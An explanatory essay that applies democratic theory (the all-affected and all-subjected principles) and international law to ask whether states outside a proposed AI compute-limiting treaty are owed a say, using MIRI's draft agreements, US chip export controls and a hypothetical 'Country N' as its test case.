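# Whether states outside an AI agreement are owed a say in the restrictions it places on them: the all-affected principle, the all-subjected principle and the law on third states

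## How AI restrictions reach states that never agreed to them

An agreement between states to limit the most powerful AI systems would also restrict people in states that never joined it. Are those people owed a say in the restrictions? The question belongs partly to democratic theory, which asks who should take part in a decision, and partly to international law, which asks whom a treaty can bind. A "say" is any share in making a decision, from a vote to a formal right to be heard. A "member" is a state that has joined the agreement, and a "non-member" is a state that has not. (Treaty lawyers call it a third state.)

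In democratic theory, the "demos" is the group of people entitled to take part in a decision. In an ordinary election, existing law fixes who belongs to it. When membership is in dispute, a vote cannot settle it, because someone must first decide who may vote. Secession, for example, may pass if only the region that wants to leave votes but fail if the whole country does. A preliminary vote on which group should decide would need an electorate of its own. Theorists call this the boundary problem, and an AI agreement raises it for the whole world. Even a fair vote among the members cannot establish whether they should have included the people outside.

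Most proposed solutions settle who belongs to the demos before anyone votes, according to whether the decision affects people, places them under a legal duty, or coerces them. Whether a restriction does any of these to an outsider depends on how it reaches that outsider, and the methods differ considerably.

Country N, an invented state that will serve as the test case, has 40 million people and has not joined the agreement. Its government plans to train its own AI model for schools, clinics and ministries that work in the national language, using 5 x 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step on a computer, and legal limits are often based on the number of them in a training run, the "training compute". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite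 an estimate of about the same size for gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP, and about 30 had done so by 2025. Country N's model would therefore take less than half of GPT-4's compute. Little published work applies democratic theory to AI restrictions, so most arguments that can be made about Country N apply theories developed for other cases.

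### Why chips are the point of control

A government that wants to stop a training run abroad has little hope of blocking the software, which anyone can copy, or the know-how, which travels with people. It has a better chance of blocking the chips, because so few companies can make them. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for fabricating the most advanced logic chips, and Scher and colleagues think that only two or three of its plants can run the process used for most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that such plants need, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A government with authority over one of these companies can make it harder for buyers anywhere to get AI chips.

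Country N does not need many chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At that rate, Country N's run would take ten years on 16 chips, or three months on about 650. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so 650 would cost about $20 million. A country of 40 million people can afford that, but it cannot make the chips itself if nobody will sell them.

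Chip controls still have gaps. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of about three each year on the estimate Scher and colleagues use. If that pace held for two years, Country N could match the ability of its planned model with less than 10^24 FLOP. This is partly why they want to restrict research into AI algorithms as well as hardware.

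### What the MIRI drafts would forbid

Researchers at MIRI have written two model agreements that use this leverage. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the "book draft"), appeared in September 2025 as a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues published the second (the "report draft") in November 2025. The drafters present both as illustrations and describe their numbers as best guesses. No government has adopted either.

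Both drafts are meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, the drafts limit training compute instead. Members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (Country N's run is five times that) and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to be reported and approved in advance, and smaller ones would face no oversight. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring.

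Those duties fall on members. The clause that matters most to outsiders, in Article I, allows only members to carry out supervised AI activity and to own and operate any chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. It denies non-members both "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". A non-member therefore loses both the right to train large models and the hardware that members may still use to run existing models and train modest new ones.

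### Four ways to reach an outsider

A restriction can reach Country N when suppliers refuse to sell to it, when a foreign government regulates goods made outside its own territory, when conditions on a chip still apply after delivery, or when other states use sabotage or force.

The simplest way for the restrictions to reach a non-member is for members to refuse to sell to it. Both drafts set a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips between members, and a presumption of denial for sales to non-members of AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would also need authorisation to sell a non-member any other chip made on a 28-nanometre process or a finer one, a class that includes ordinary phone and laptop processors. A refusal of this kind puts a legal duty only on the seller. Country N's government has received no order and broken no rule, but it cannot get the chips. It could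 still rent computing power in members' data centres, where inspectors would hold it to the same training limits. Scher and colleagues observe that members could refuse to rent to it as well, and they count the right to own chips as an incentive to join.

A state's refusal to sell binds only its own sellers, but an extraterritorial rule claims to govern conduct outside the territory of the state that made it. The leading example in the chip trade is the US foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. Suppose a distributor in Singapore wants to ship Country N a server that a Malaysian factory built around a Taiwanese chip. No American company takes part in the sale, and the server never enters the United States. American law still determines whether the distributor needs a licence,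 whether or not international law permits this. For advanced computing chips, the rule applies to every destination, and the US government kept that scope in its latest revision, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes.

Some export conditions still apply after the chips are sold. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, adopted one for data centres outside the United States. An operator now needs a licence to supply a large amount of computing power to a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", equal to about 760 H100s, so Country N's 650 chips would fall just below it. According to Morrison Foerster, a change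 of customers can trigger the requirement long after the original export, and it binds whoever then holds the chips, even if that person had no part in the first sale. This was a considerable change, because BIS had treated renting out cloud computing as entirely outside its export rules since 2009, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

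A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would add checks on where exported chips are. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations, or signals that reveal a chip's location. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it, though they put nothing in writing. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal training, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" audits when only surprise visits would catch a smuggler.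 Scher and colleagues go further for chips in the facilities of an agreement's own members. They list remote deactivation among the possible controls, so that the governing council could switch off chips whose use it cannot verify.

Finally, Article XII of the drafts allows sabotage and force. Under the book draft, a member with credible evidence that any state, member or not, is developing superintelligence or is about to do so may take "protective actions". These include cyber operations, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft bases this power on self-defence. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, may not be a pretext for conquest or regime change, and must come with a public statement of its purpose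 and the conditions for ending it. MIRI describe a similar scheme in the report draft.

This power is broader than it looks because the drafters presume, in a definition near the start of both texts, that any AI development which breaks the training limits without authorisation aims at superintelligence. Country N's run is over 10^24 FLOP and has no authorisation. On a plain reading, its language model for schools and clinics counts as an attempt to build a machine that could destroy humanity, and the data centre that trains it becomes a permitted target. The drafters evidently thought a state could break limits it never accepted, since Article XII expressly covers non-members that act "in violation of" the agreement's articles.

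### What is in force in December 2026

No international agreement caps training compute. The 10^24 limit, the reservation of chips to members and the protective actions are all proposals. The restrictions that do exist are national export controls, and BIS runs the American ones to a different end from MIRI's: it wants to keep computing power away from the military and intelligence services of rival states. (A reader of the American documents should know that BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", following an executive order. The phrase there covers AI in general.)

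BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates the controls to 7 October 2022. Since November 2023 BIS has also required a licence for advanced chips going to any company headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the company operates. It restated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing, with countries sorted into tiers, and controlled the export of some AI models' weights, the numbers that training produces. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS never did.

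The AI Diffusion Rule's formal replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It replaces the worldwide licence requirement with a list of places. Countries already on BIS's lists of concern need licences for advanced chips, as they did before the AI Diffusion Rule. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need them too, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. An American-owned company in those five countries can import the chips without a licence if the exporter files reports, so a Brazilian company in São Paulo needs Washington's permission for a purchase that an American-owned competitor in the same city can make without it. BIS also restricted how chip designers in countries under a licence requirement can have advanced chips fabricated abroad. It warned governments that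 it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

In January 2026 BIS loosened some of the controls, moving certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Congress may partly reverse this. On 4 December, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that three export-control bills were about to join the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. A day earlier, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had signalled support for the measures for the first time, in a Politico story relayed by Political Wire (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip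 Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). In early December, neither these measures nor the location checks in the Chip Security Act had become law.

If Country N is on none of BIS's lists and its buyer has no Chinese parent company, it can currently order its 650 H100s without an American licence. No treaty forbids the training run. Under either MIRI draft, the order would meet a presumption of denial, and the training run could lead to an attack.

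### Who makes the decisions

The two drafts contain most of the same restrictions but differ sharply over who governs them. In the book draft, each member has one vote in a conference that meets at least once a year. The conference sets overall policy and the budget, and elects part of a 15-seat executive council. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten rotate among regions. The council decides most matters by majority. In an emergency, the agency's director-general can change the training limits alone, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

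Scher and colleagues dropped the conference. Their council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by unanimous agreement. It may invite other states to join its discussions and may expand. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every training run above 10^22 FLOP in any member state. The drafters defend the arrangement on practical grounds: these two countries lead in AI, no agreement can work without them, and a small council can amend the rules quickly.

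If Country N joined under the book draft, it would get one vote in the conference and a chance at a council seat. Under the report draft, it would take on a member's duties and gain access to chips, but would have no guaranteed vote. If it stayed out, it would have no formal role under either draft. Only members can file complaints about misuse of protective actions, so if a strike destroyed Country N's data centre by mistake, a member state would have to raise the matter on its behalf. A territory might also end up in this position for reasons other than weakness. Scher and colleagues expect that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections without being a party, much as it does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

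American export controls give outsiders hardly any more say. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November 2026 rule, according to BIS (2026). The rule took effect on the day it was published, with public comments due by 19 January 2027. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting one of two other American officials. Foreign governments have other ways to press their case. US partners and allies protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before the administration abandoned it, according to Morrison Foerster, but nothing obliged the US government to listen.

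## The all-affected principle: a say for everyone whose interests are at stake

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, so foreigners whom American export controls hurt would have a claim to a say in those controls. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, supports the principle with the case of Barsebäck, a nuclear power station on the south coast of Sweden. The Swedish parliament controlled the choice of site, and Danes had hardly any influence over it. Yet all of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometres of the plant, and Danes would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident.

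According to a maxim in the sixth-century Code of Justinian, what touches all alike needs the approval of all. It began as a rule of Roman private law, as Warren notes in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, and democratic theorists took it up only in recent decades. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, quote the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1970 formulation, that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he soon saw a problem with it. A friend in Latin America had remarked, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections because the results affected them so profoundly. Brazilian chip buyers, who have needed an American licence since November 2026, could now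 make the same argument more strongly.

Dahl had governments in mind, but many later writers also apply the principle to companies, charities and other bodies, so it can cover a treaty council or an export office. A say can take forms other than a vote. Fung and Gray mention the right to speak in a public forum, and a duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect other people.

### From actual effects to possible ones

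It is hard to say whom a decision affects. If only people whose lives it actually changes deserve a say, then who should get a vote can depend on the result of the vote. Suppose the members of an AI agreement are voting on whether to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If the ban passes, Country N loses its planned model, so its people should have had a say. If the ban fails, nothing changes for the people of Country N, so they had no claim to a say.

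The problem is worse if Country N's votes would have been enough to defeat the ban, because then either choice of electorate turns out to be wrong. If its people vote, the ban fails and nothing changes for them, so they had no claim to a vote. If they are left out, the ban passes and affects them, so the members were wrong to exclude them.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin set out this circularity in an influential article, *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz 2015) illustrates it with a choice between one option that would affect only A and another that would affect only B. Intuitively, both A and B should take part, whichever option wins. The natural solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect.

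That works for a fixed list of options, but someone has to draw up the list. Suppose the negotiators consider only two caps, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Country N's training run of 5 x 10^24 FLOP would be illegal under either, so its people have no stake in the choice between them as far as that AI model is concerned, even though an option the negotiators never considered would have allowed it. Goodin therefore counts everyone who could be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda, which includes almost everyone. A dollar or an hour spent on one project could always have gone to another that would have helped someone elsewhere. In a passage that Lagerspetz quotes, Goodin concludes that, ideally, almost everyone on Earth could vote on almost every decision, wherever it is made. He accepts that many people will find this wildly impractical, and asks which feasible arrangements would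 come closest to it.

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, narrows the test slightly. The electorate should include everyone whom some possible decision, on some possible agenda, would *probably* affect. "Probably" excludes far-fetched effects, but the test still covers any possible agenda, and he still arrives at a single global democracy. He concedes that this may be politically impossible, and that it may even be wrong to pursue it while people care so little about strangers.

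Arrhenius thinks the circle can be broken without going so far. He holds that a decision affects you if the options actually available differ in value for you. In his example, group Y would lose ten units under Policy 1 and neither gain nor lose under Policy 2, so it has ten units at stake whichever policy is chosen. By this test, Country N is clearly affected by a choice between a 10^24 cap and no cap, but may not be affected by a choice between 10^23 and 10^24. Whoever controls the agenda therefore still has some control over who counts as affected. Arrhenius says that a full account of influence would have to cover influence over the agenda, but he doesn't supply one.

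Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes another middle course. The demos that governs a state should include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. This rules out purely imaginary agendas but doesn't shrink the electorate much for decisions about chips. BIS could add Country N to its list of restricted destinations, as it added Brazil, and the consequences would be foreseeable. Country N's people would therefore already belong to the American demos, even while they are still free to buy chips. Dahl's friend and the people of most other countries that import advanced chips would also be entitled to vote.

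### Who has something at stake in a cap

Country N's people qualify on two grounds. The cap would deprive them of their planned language model, and it might also spare them a catastrophe. If the MIRI researchers are right that superintelligence could destroy humanity, decisions about frontier training partly determine whether people in Country N live. If a cap lowered the chance of such a disaster by only 0.1 percentage points, it would save an expected 40,000 lives in a population of 40 million. A reader who thinks MIRI is badly wrong will put that figure near zero, but Country N's people would still qualify because they would lose the model.

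Lagerspetz holds that only harms can create a right to participate. The second ground can meet this condition even though being spared a disaster is a benefit, because the members could also reject the cap and leave Country N exposed to whatever risk there is. A test that covers all the options has to count both the lost model and the danger. A nurse in Country N may have an interest both in having the model and in avoiding the danger, and the principle gives her a say whichever she favours.

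Nearly everyone else on Earth qualifies for a say in the same way. People in member states would also be safer if the danger is real, and would also lose any benefits the banned models might have brought them. Fung and Gray open with a case that resembles a cap on AI, in that a few people in one place make a decision that affects everybody, unevenly. In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Governments with no say in the project respond by sending spies and, in one case, soldiers.

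The principle may extend even further, to people not yet born, because human extinction would matter to them too. Goodin thinks the principle covers their interests and that guardians might represent them. Lagerspetz leaves them out because they can't take part in politics now.

### Can an electorate be too large?

Lagerspetz objects that a principle which includes everyone can't do what theorists adopted it to do, which was to draw boundaries between decision-making groups. On Goodin's reading, there are ideally no boundaries to draw. Nor can one simply fall back on the next largest group. If a world vote on AI is unworkable, it doesn't follow that the agreement's members should vote instead, because the reasons against a world vote may also count against a vote by members.

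Goodin replies that including too many people does no harm. He assumes that people vote according to their interests, so those with nothing at stake will vote at random and won't affect the result. Lagerspetz tests this on a decision that affects 1,000 people but not a million others. He grants that the million would split evenly or stay at home if they really had nothing at stake, but real voters bring old prejudices, mistaken ideas of their own interests, and opinions about how other people should live. If Goodin were right, a large group could annex a small one without doing harm, as long as the annexed people kept their votes.

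Lagerspetz understates the problem for Goodin. A million people who vote at random will rarely split exactly in half. The standard deviation of the gap between the two sides is 1,000 votes, as many as the whole affected group has. So even if all 1,000 affected people vote the same way, they will lose about one time in six.

An AI cap raises a different problem, because hardly anyone is indifferent to it. Country N's people make up about half a percent of the world's population. They could take part in a global vote, but they would lose whenever most other people preferred to keep their data centre switched off. Anna Stilz, whose criticisms Fung and Gray summarise, makes a related point about the Navajo, who may lack the votes to defend their interests in the larger American electorate. Weighting votes by stakes might help, but that is a further proposal with its own difficulties.

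### Which interests count, and for which decisions?

Applying the principle requires deciding which effects matter. Schaffer (2012), in *The boundaries of transnational democracy*, argues that this is a highly political question, because any answer rests on a disputable theory of interests. In the case of AI, if only survival and similarly basic interests count, Country N's people qualify because a catastrophe would kill them, but the language model they want to develop may be dismissed as a mere convenience. They would then have a say only as potential victims, not as would-be developers. Mark Warren, however, gives special importance to self-development and self-determination. A country that wants to teach its children in its own language, on a system it controls, can plausibly claim that both are at stake.

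Arrhenius replies that theorists can work out which interests count by argument rather than by vote, as utilitarians do with the nature of well-being. He also thinks that some real effects should carry no weight. If a neighbour's taste in books disgusts you, your well-being may suffer, but that gives you no right to influence what the neighbour reads. This seems a fair defence of the principle as an ideal, but it helps less when a treaty body has to apply a particular theory to people who reject it. The MIRI drafts already contain a presumption under which Country N's clinic software would count as an attempt at superintelligence, and Country N's government would have had no part in writing it.

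Schaffer also thinks the principle is too demanding to apply. It would require either changing political boundaries with every issue or somehow ensuring that politics affects only the members of one closed community, and all of them equally. Dahl thought American local government already tended somewhat toward different boundaries for different issues. In 1970 he reported 1,467 political entities in the New York metropolitan region, and eleven layers of government above the citizens of Fridley, Minnesota. Goodin avoids the problem by making the whole world a single electorate for every issue. Arrhenius answers that an ideal can still be used to compare arrangements even when nobody can fully carry it out.

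An AI agreement is less exposed to this objection than a state, because it deals with one subject, but its decisions would still affect different people. The level of the training cap affects everyone, while refusing 650 chips mainly affects Country N and its suppliers. An attack on a data centre affects the people who live around it far more than anyone else. Schaffer considers applying the principle to the rules for making decisions instead of to each decision. Outsiders might then help decide how the agreement sets its limits and hears complaints, but have no part in decisions on individual licences. But choosing those rules is also a decision that affects people, so the members would still need some other way to decide who takes part in it.

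### When being affected is no wrong

An effect on your interests often seems to give you no claim to a say, though the argument so far has assumed that it does. Arrhenius discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, yet hardly anyone would suggest that the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Similar cases are common in commerce. A bakery's owner may go out of business because a better bakery opens across the street, but isn't entitled to vote on whether it opens.

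Arrhenius thinks the principle can survive the example of the suitors, because a say can take many forms and people can have different amounts of it. The suitors may plead their case and send flowers, but the woman may ignore them, because her interest in choosing her own husband is important enough to give her a veto. This saves the principle from an absurd result, but the woman's freedom now explains nearly everything about who gets to decide, and the suitors' interests explain very little. In *Why the All-Affected Principle Is Groundless*, Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021) ask the more basic question of why being affected should ground a right to take part at all.

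Miklosi (2012), in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, argues that the case for global democracy doesn't adequately specify what is supposedly wrong with being affected. Where it does seem wrong that people are affected without being able to participate, he thinks inequality rather than exclusion fully explains the wrong.

This suggests that Country N would have little to complain about if one chip manufacturer simply preferred other customers. Under the MIRI drafts, however, governments would instruct the major suppliers to refuse to sell to it, and members would keep hardware that they denied to everyone outside. On Miklosi's approach, Country N's grievance would be that unequal treatment and the unequal power behind it. A vote might be one remedy, but equal access to chips under equal limits might be a better one, even if Country N still had no part in setting the limits.

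The Brexit referendum greatly affected Laura Valentini, another of the writers whom Fung and Gray discuss, but as a non-citizen she could not vote in it. She concludes that she was entitled to some influence because she contributed to the cooperative arrangements that sustain the United Kingdom, rather than because the referendum affected her. By that standard, Taiwan would have a stronger claim than Country N, since any scheme to control AI chips depends on Taiwanese factories.

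### Keeping the principle without a world electorate

Some of the principle's defenders never wanted a global demos. Boudou, in *In Defense of the All-Affected Principle*, uses it to assess how transnational participation and representation work in practice. Fung and Gray report that Terry Macdonald applies it to the mix of companies, governments and advocacy groups that governs global supply chains. For example, people who live near a mine may be entitled to bypass their own government and take part directly in regulating the company. Macdonald offers no single model of inclusion, since the right form depends on the institution and what it can do.

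Under this approach, Country N would seek a say where it could change something. A council that exists to stop large training runs can't give Country N its model, whoever sits on it. An office that licenses chips, or shares out time in members' monitored data centres, could at least help it train a smaller one. A guaranteed hearing at such an office might do more for Country N's clinics than one vote among a hundred in a conference. The weakness of this approach is that it starts from existing institutions, which the states that already control the chips would have designed.

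The principle can also serve as a warning sign. Fung and Gray describe a modest version: if a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it, something may be wrong. Further investigation may show that the real trouble is a violation of rights or unequal citizenship. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi similarly uses the principle to diagnose democratic deficits in global policy, with child labour as a case. A ban on child labour is meant to protect working children, but it can take away income they depend on, and they have no vote on it. The MIRI drafters likewise justify denying chips to outsiders as a way of protecting everyone. Even if the drafters are right about the danger, people in Country N might have chosen other terms of protection.

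Eva Erman and Markus Furendal apply democratic theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*. They argue that the legitimacy of global AI governance depends on how institutions reach their decisions as well as on good outcomes, and that it requires at least a democratic minimum. They conclude that much existing AI governance lacks properties it would need to be legitimate. On this view, an agreement could prevent a catastrophe and still be illegitimate. The report draft, with its council of two governments, would probably have trouble meeting any such minimum.

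Despite his objections, Lagerspetz also keeps a weaker version of the principle, in which a decision that significantly affects your life gives you a prima facie right to be heard. This might mean being consulted, lodging a complaint or asking for the decision to be reconsidered. He observes that the US government's decisions may affect him more than those of his own government in Finland. He doesn't think this entitles him to take part in American politics, but it may oblige the US government to take his interests into account. Even this weaker right would improve the position of Country N, which could not file a complaint under the book draft.

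Many people inside the agreement have the same right. A company founder in a member state who has to abandon a training run has as good a claim to a hearing as a minister in Country N. Under the book draft, the founder's government would at least have a vote. Under the report draft, most members would not be guaranteed one, so their people would have the same complaint as the people of Country N.

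## The all-subjected principle: what it takes to be subject to a rule

A founder in a member state who finishes a banned training run breaks the law. A lack of chips can stop a laboratory in Country N from training its model just as surely as a ban would, but the laboratory breaks no law, and nobody has ordered it to stop. This difference doesn't matter under the all-affected principle. It may be decisive under the all-subjected principle, which holds that everyone subjected to a decision or a body of law should have a say in making it. Under that principle, being harmed by a decision doesn't by itself entitle someone to a say.

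Goodin and Arrhenius examine the principle in a working paper in Bowman's collection *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022). They connect it with Rousseau and Kant, for whom autonomous people give laws to themselves. Other people govern you if they make rules that you have to follow, but not if they only make your life harder, as a competitor does by running a better bakery across the street from yours.

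In *The Boundaries of Democracy* (2023), the political scientist Ludvig Beckman imagines a country that raises safety standards in its factories, so that foreign customers pay more for its goods. It would be strange to give those customers a vote on the country's labour law, because it affects what they pay but they have no duty to obey it. Many people also like the all-subjected principle because it seems to leave existing electorates roughly as they are, although Goodin and Arrhenius think this is mistaken.

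Dahl moved towards the all-subjected principle. By 1979 he was writing that every person subject to a government and its laws has an unqualified right to belong to the demos, and in 1989 he made exceptions for transients and for people incapable of caring for themselves. He never settled what subjection is. Beckman points out that Dahl sometimes describes subjects as people "compelled to obey", and more often as people under binding decisions or under the state's authority. In an ordinary national election the same people usually fit all of these descriptions, but people in Country N may not.

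### Duties, penalties and permanent residence

On the simplest account, you are subject to a rule if it imposes a legal duty on you, or at least claims to. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, states this version of the principle as a test, under which you should be entitled to take part in a democratic decision if and only if it legally binds you. A rule can impose a duty without carrying a penalty. Goodin and Arrhenius mention that Sweden's law against jaywalking carries no fine, and neither does Singapore's rule against taking durians, a pungent fruit, on buses.

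Another account asks whether a court could hold you to answer for breaking the rule. This is liability in the lawyer's sense, and it has nothing to do with the odds of getting caught. In 2012 the Obama administration announced that it would not prosecute or expel certain people who had come to the United States illegally as children, yet immigration law still applied to them. Similarly, a chip reseller in Country N may be too small for American investigators to bother with and still be liable under American export law. (Other theorists ask whether the state coerces you, which needs a separate discussion.)

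Neither account settles whether a rule applies to people who never do the thing it regulates. Take a rule against re-exporting controlled chips without a licence. On the narrow-scope reading, *if you hold a controlled chip, then you have a duty* not to re-export it unlicensed. A nurse in Country N holds no such chip, so she has no duty. On the wide-scope reading, *you have a duty* not to re-export controlled chips unlicensed *if you hold any*. Everyone has that duty, including the nurse, who fulfils it because she has no chips to export. The all-subjected principle would therefore give a say in the same rule only to people who hold controlled chips on the first reading, and to all of humanity on the second.

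Goodin and Arrhenius think the principle's defenders do best to combine a narrow reading of the conditions that fix a law's jurisdiction, such as being in Sweden, with a wide reading of the conditions in its content, such as driving a car. Everyone in Sweden, including people who never drive, then gets a vote on Swedish traffic law, but people in Australia don't. But this assumes that votes should follow existing jurisdictions, which is what the defenders were supposed to prove.

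It also works badly for chips. American export law applies to the reseller because of the goods she holds, regardless of where she lives or her nationality. The theory doesn't determine whether "holding a chip made with American technology" is a condition of jurisdiction, in which case only the holders get a vote, or part of the rule's content, in which case everyone does.

Claudio López-Guerra (2005) avoids this problem by looking at more than one rule at a time. In a passage that Andrić quotes, he holds that the demos should include everyone who lives permanently under a polity's laws and binding decisions. That excludes long-term emigrants. It also excludes tourists, although a tourist who parks by a fire hydrant has to pay the fine. The reseller is excluded from American elections because she lives under the laws of Country N, even though a foreign law governs part of her business.

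The political theorist David Miller similarly asks whether a significant portion of a state's laws applies to you. Goodin and Arrhenius object that laws are hard to count, since a legislature can put the same obligations into one statute or twenty. The few laws that apply to you may also be the ones that matter most. If the reseller makes her living from used servers, the American rule may shape her life more than most of the laws her own parliament passes. Weighting each law by its importance to her would mean measuring how much the laws affect her, which the all-subjected principle was supposed to avoid.

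### Laws for everyone, everywhere

Goodin argued in *Enfranchising all subjected, worldwide* (2016) that the all-subjected principle also leads to a worldwide electorate, because states regularly make laws that apply to foreigners abroad. States have long claimed a right to prosecute anyone who counterfeits their currency, wherever the counterfeiting takes place. They claim the same right over pirates, and many now claim it over anyone who plans or assists terrorism anywhere. If such laws place duties on everyone, everyone is subject to them, and foreigners should have a vote at least on those laws. Goodin restates the argument in a chapter of Fung and Gray's collection *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024).

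American chip rules fit this argument well. The reseller in Country N has a claim to a vote on them even if nobody will ever prosecute her and she doesn't want to re-export anything. Her claim doesn't obviously extend to the rest of American law. Goodin compares giving people a vote on only some of a state's laws to federal systems, which routinely give different levels of government authority over different matters. So one could imagine a special electorate for export controls.

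Andrić accepts that laws of this kind give foreigners a claim to a say, but denies that this counts against the principle. A state that binds foreigners without giving them a say governs people who have no part in governing, and a democrat should object to that. The state can avoid the problem by not making laws for foreigners. That would not be enough under Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, because people abroad count as affected even by laws the state could have made but didn't. Andrić adds that other ideals may sometimes outweigh the democratic one, so it might be right to punish pirates without consulting the world, even though something of democratic value is lost.

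His reply means that the United States could meet the reseller's complaint either by giving her a say in the re-export rule or by repealing it and controlling only what exporters do on American soil. Repeal would leave her free to sell her servers to anyone. But the government could also respond by forbidding anyone to ship chips to her, and that would pass Andrić's test.

A state with no right to bind foreigners may claim to impose a duty on them and fail. Goodin and Arrhenius consider the view that nobody needs a vote on such a rule, because it leaves their real duties unchanged. They think a complaint remains, because it is presumptuous to claim to bind people over whom you have no authority, and doubly so to do it without giving them a vote. This seems right, but the obvious remedy is to withdraw the claim, since a vote would be odd compensation for a duty the foreigners never had.

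### Can a state subject anyone outside its territory?

Beckman rejects an earlier step in Goodin's argument. He thinks that Goodin infers the extent of subjection from the text of the law, when it depends on what legal institutions can do. In *The Subjects of Collectively Binding Decisions* (2014), Beckman compared accounts based on legal duties and powers with one that combined duties with state institutions, and found that they differ most clearly over people who live outside the state. In his 2023 book, he concludes that a state subjects none of these people.

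Beckman follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz on what it means to claim authority. In Raz's account, an authority claims to give people "exclusionary" reasons, which rule out acting on other considerations. A driver, for instance, is supposed to obey the speed limit without weighing it against being late for work. Every state claims this kind of authority over the people it governs.

If a law's wording were enough to subject people to it, everyone would be subject to the murder law of every legal system. They would also have contradictory duties, since some states forbid what others permit. Beckman thinks two legal systems can't both have final authority over the same act, even where their laws agree.

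He therefore proposes what he calls the legal determination account. You are subject to a state's law only if its institutions can determine that the law applies to you, and can do so to the exclusion of rival legal systems. Courts make many of these determinations, but other public bodies make them too. The test explains why nobody is subject to a statute that officials have long ignored, or to Roman law, although a historian could work out what Roman law required. It doesn't require anyone to prosecute you, so a thief who gets away was still subject to the law against theft.

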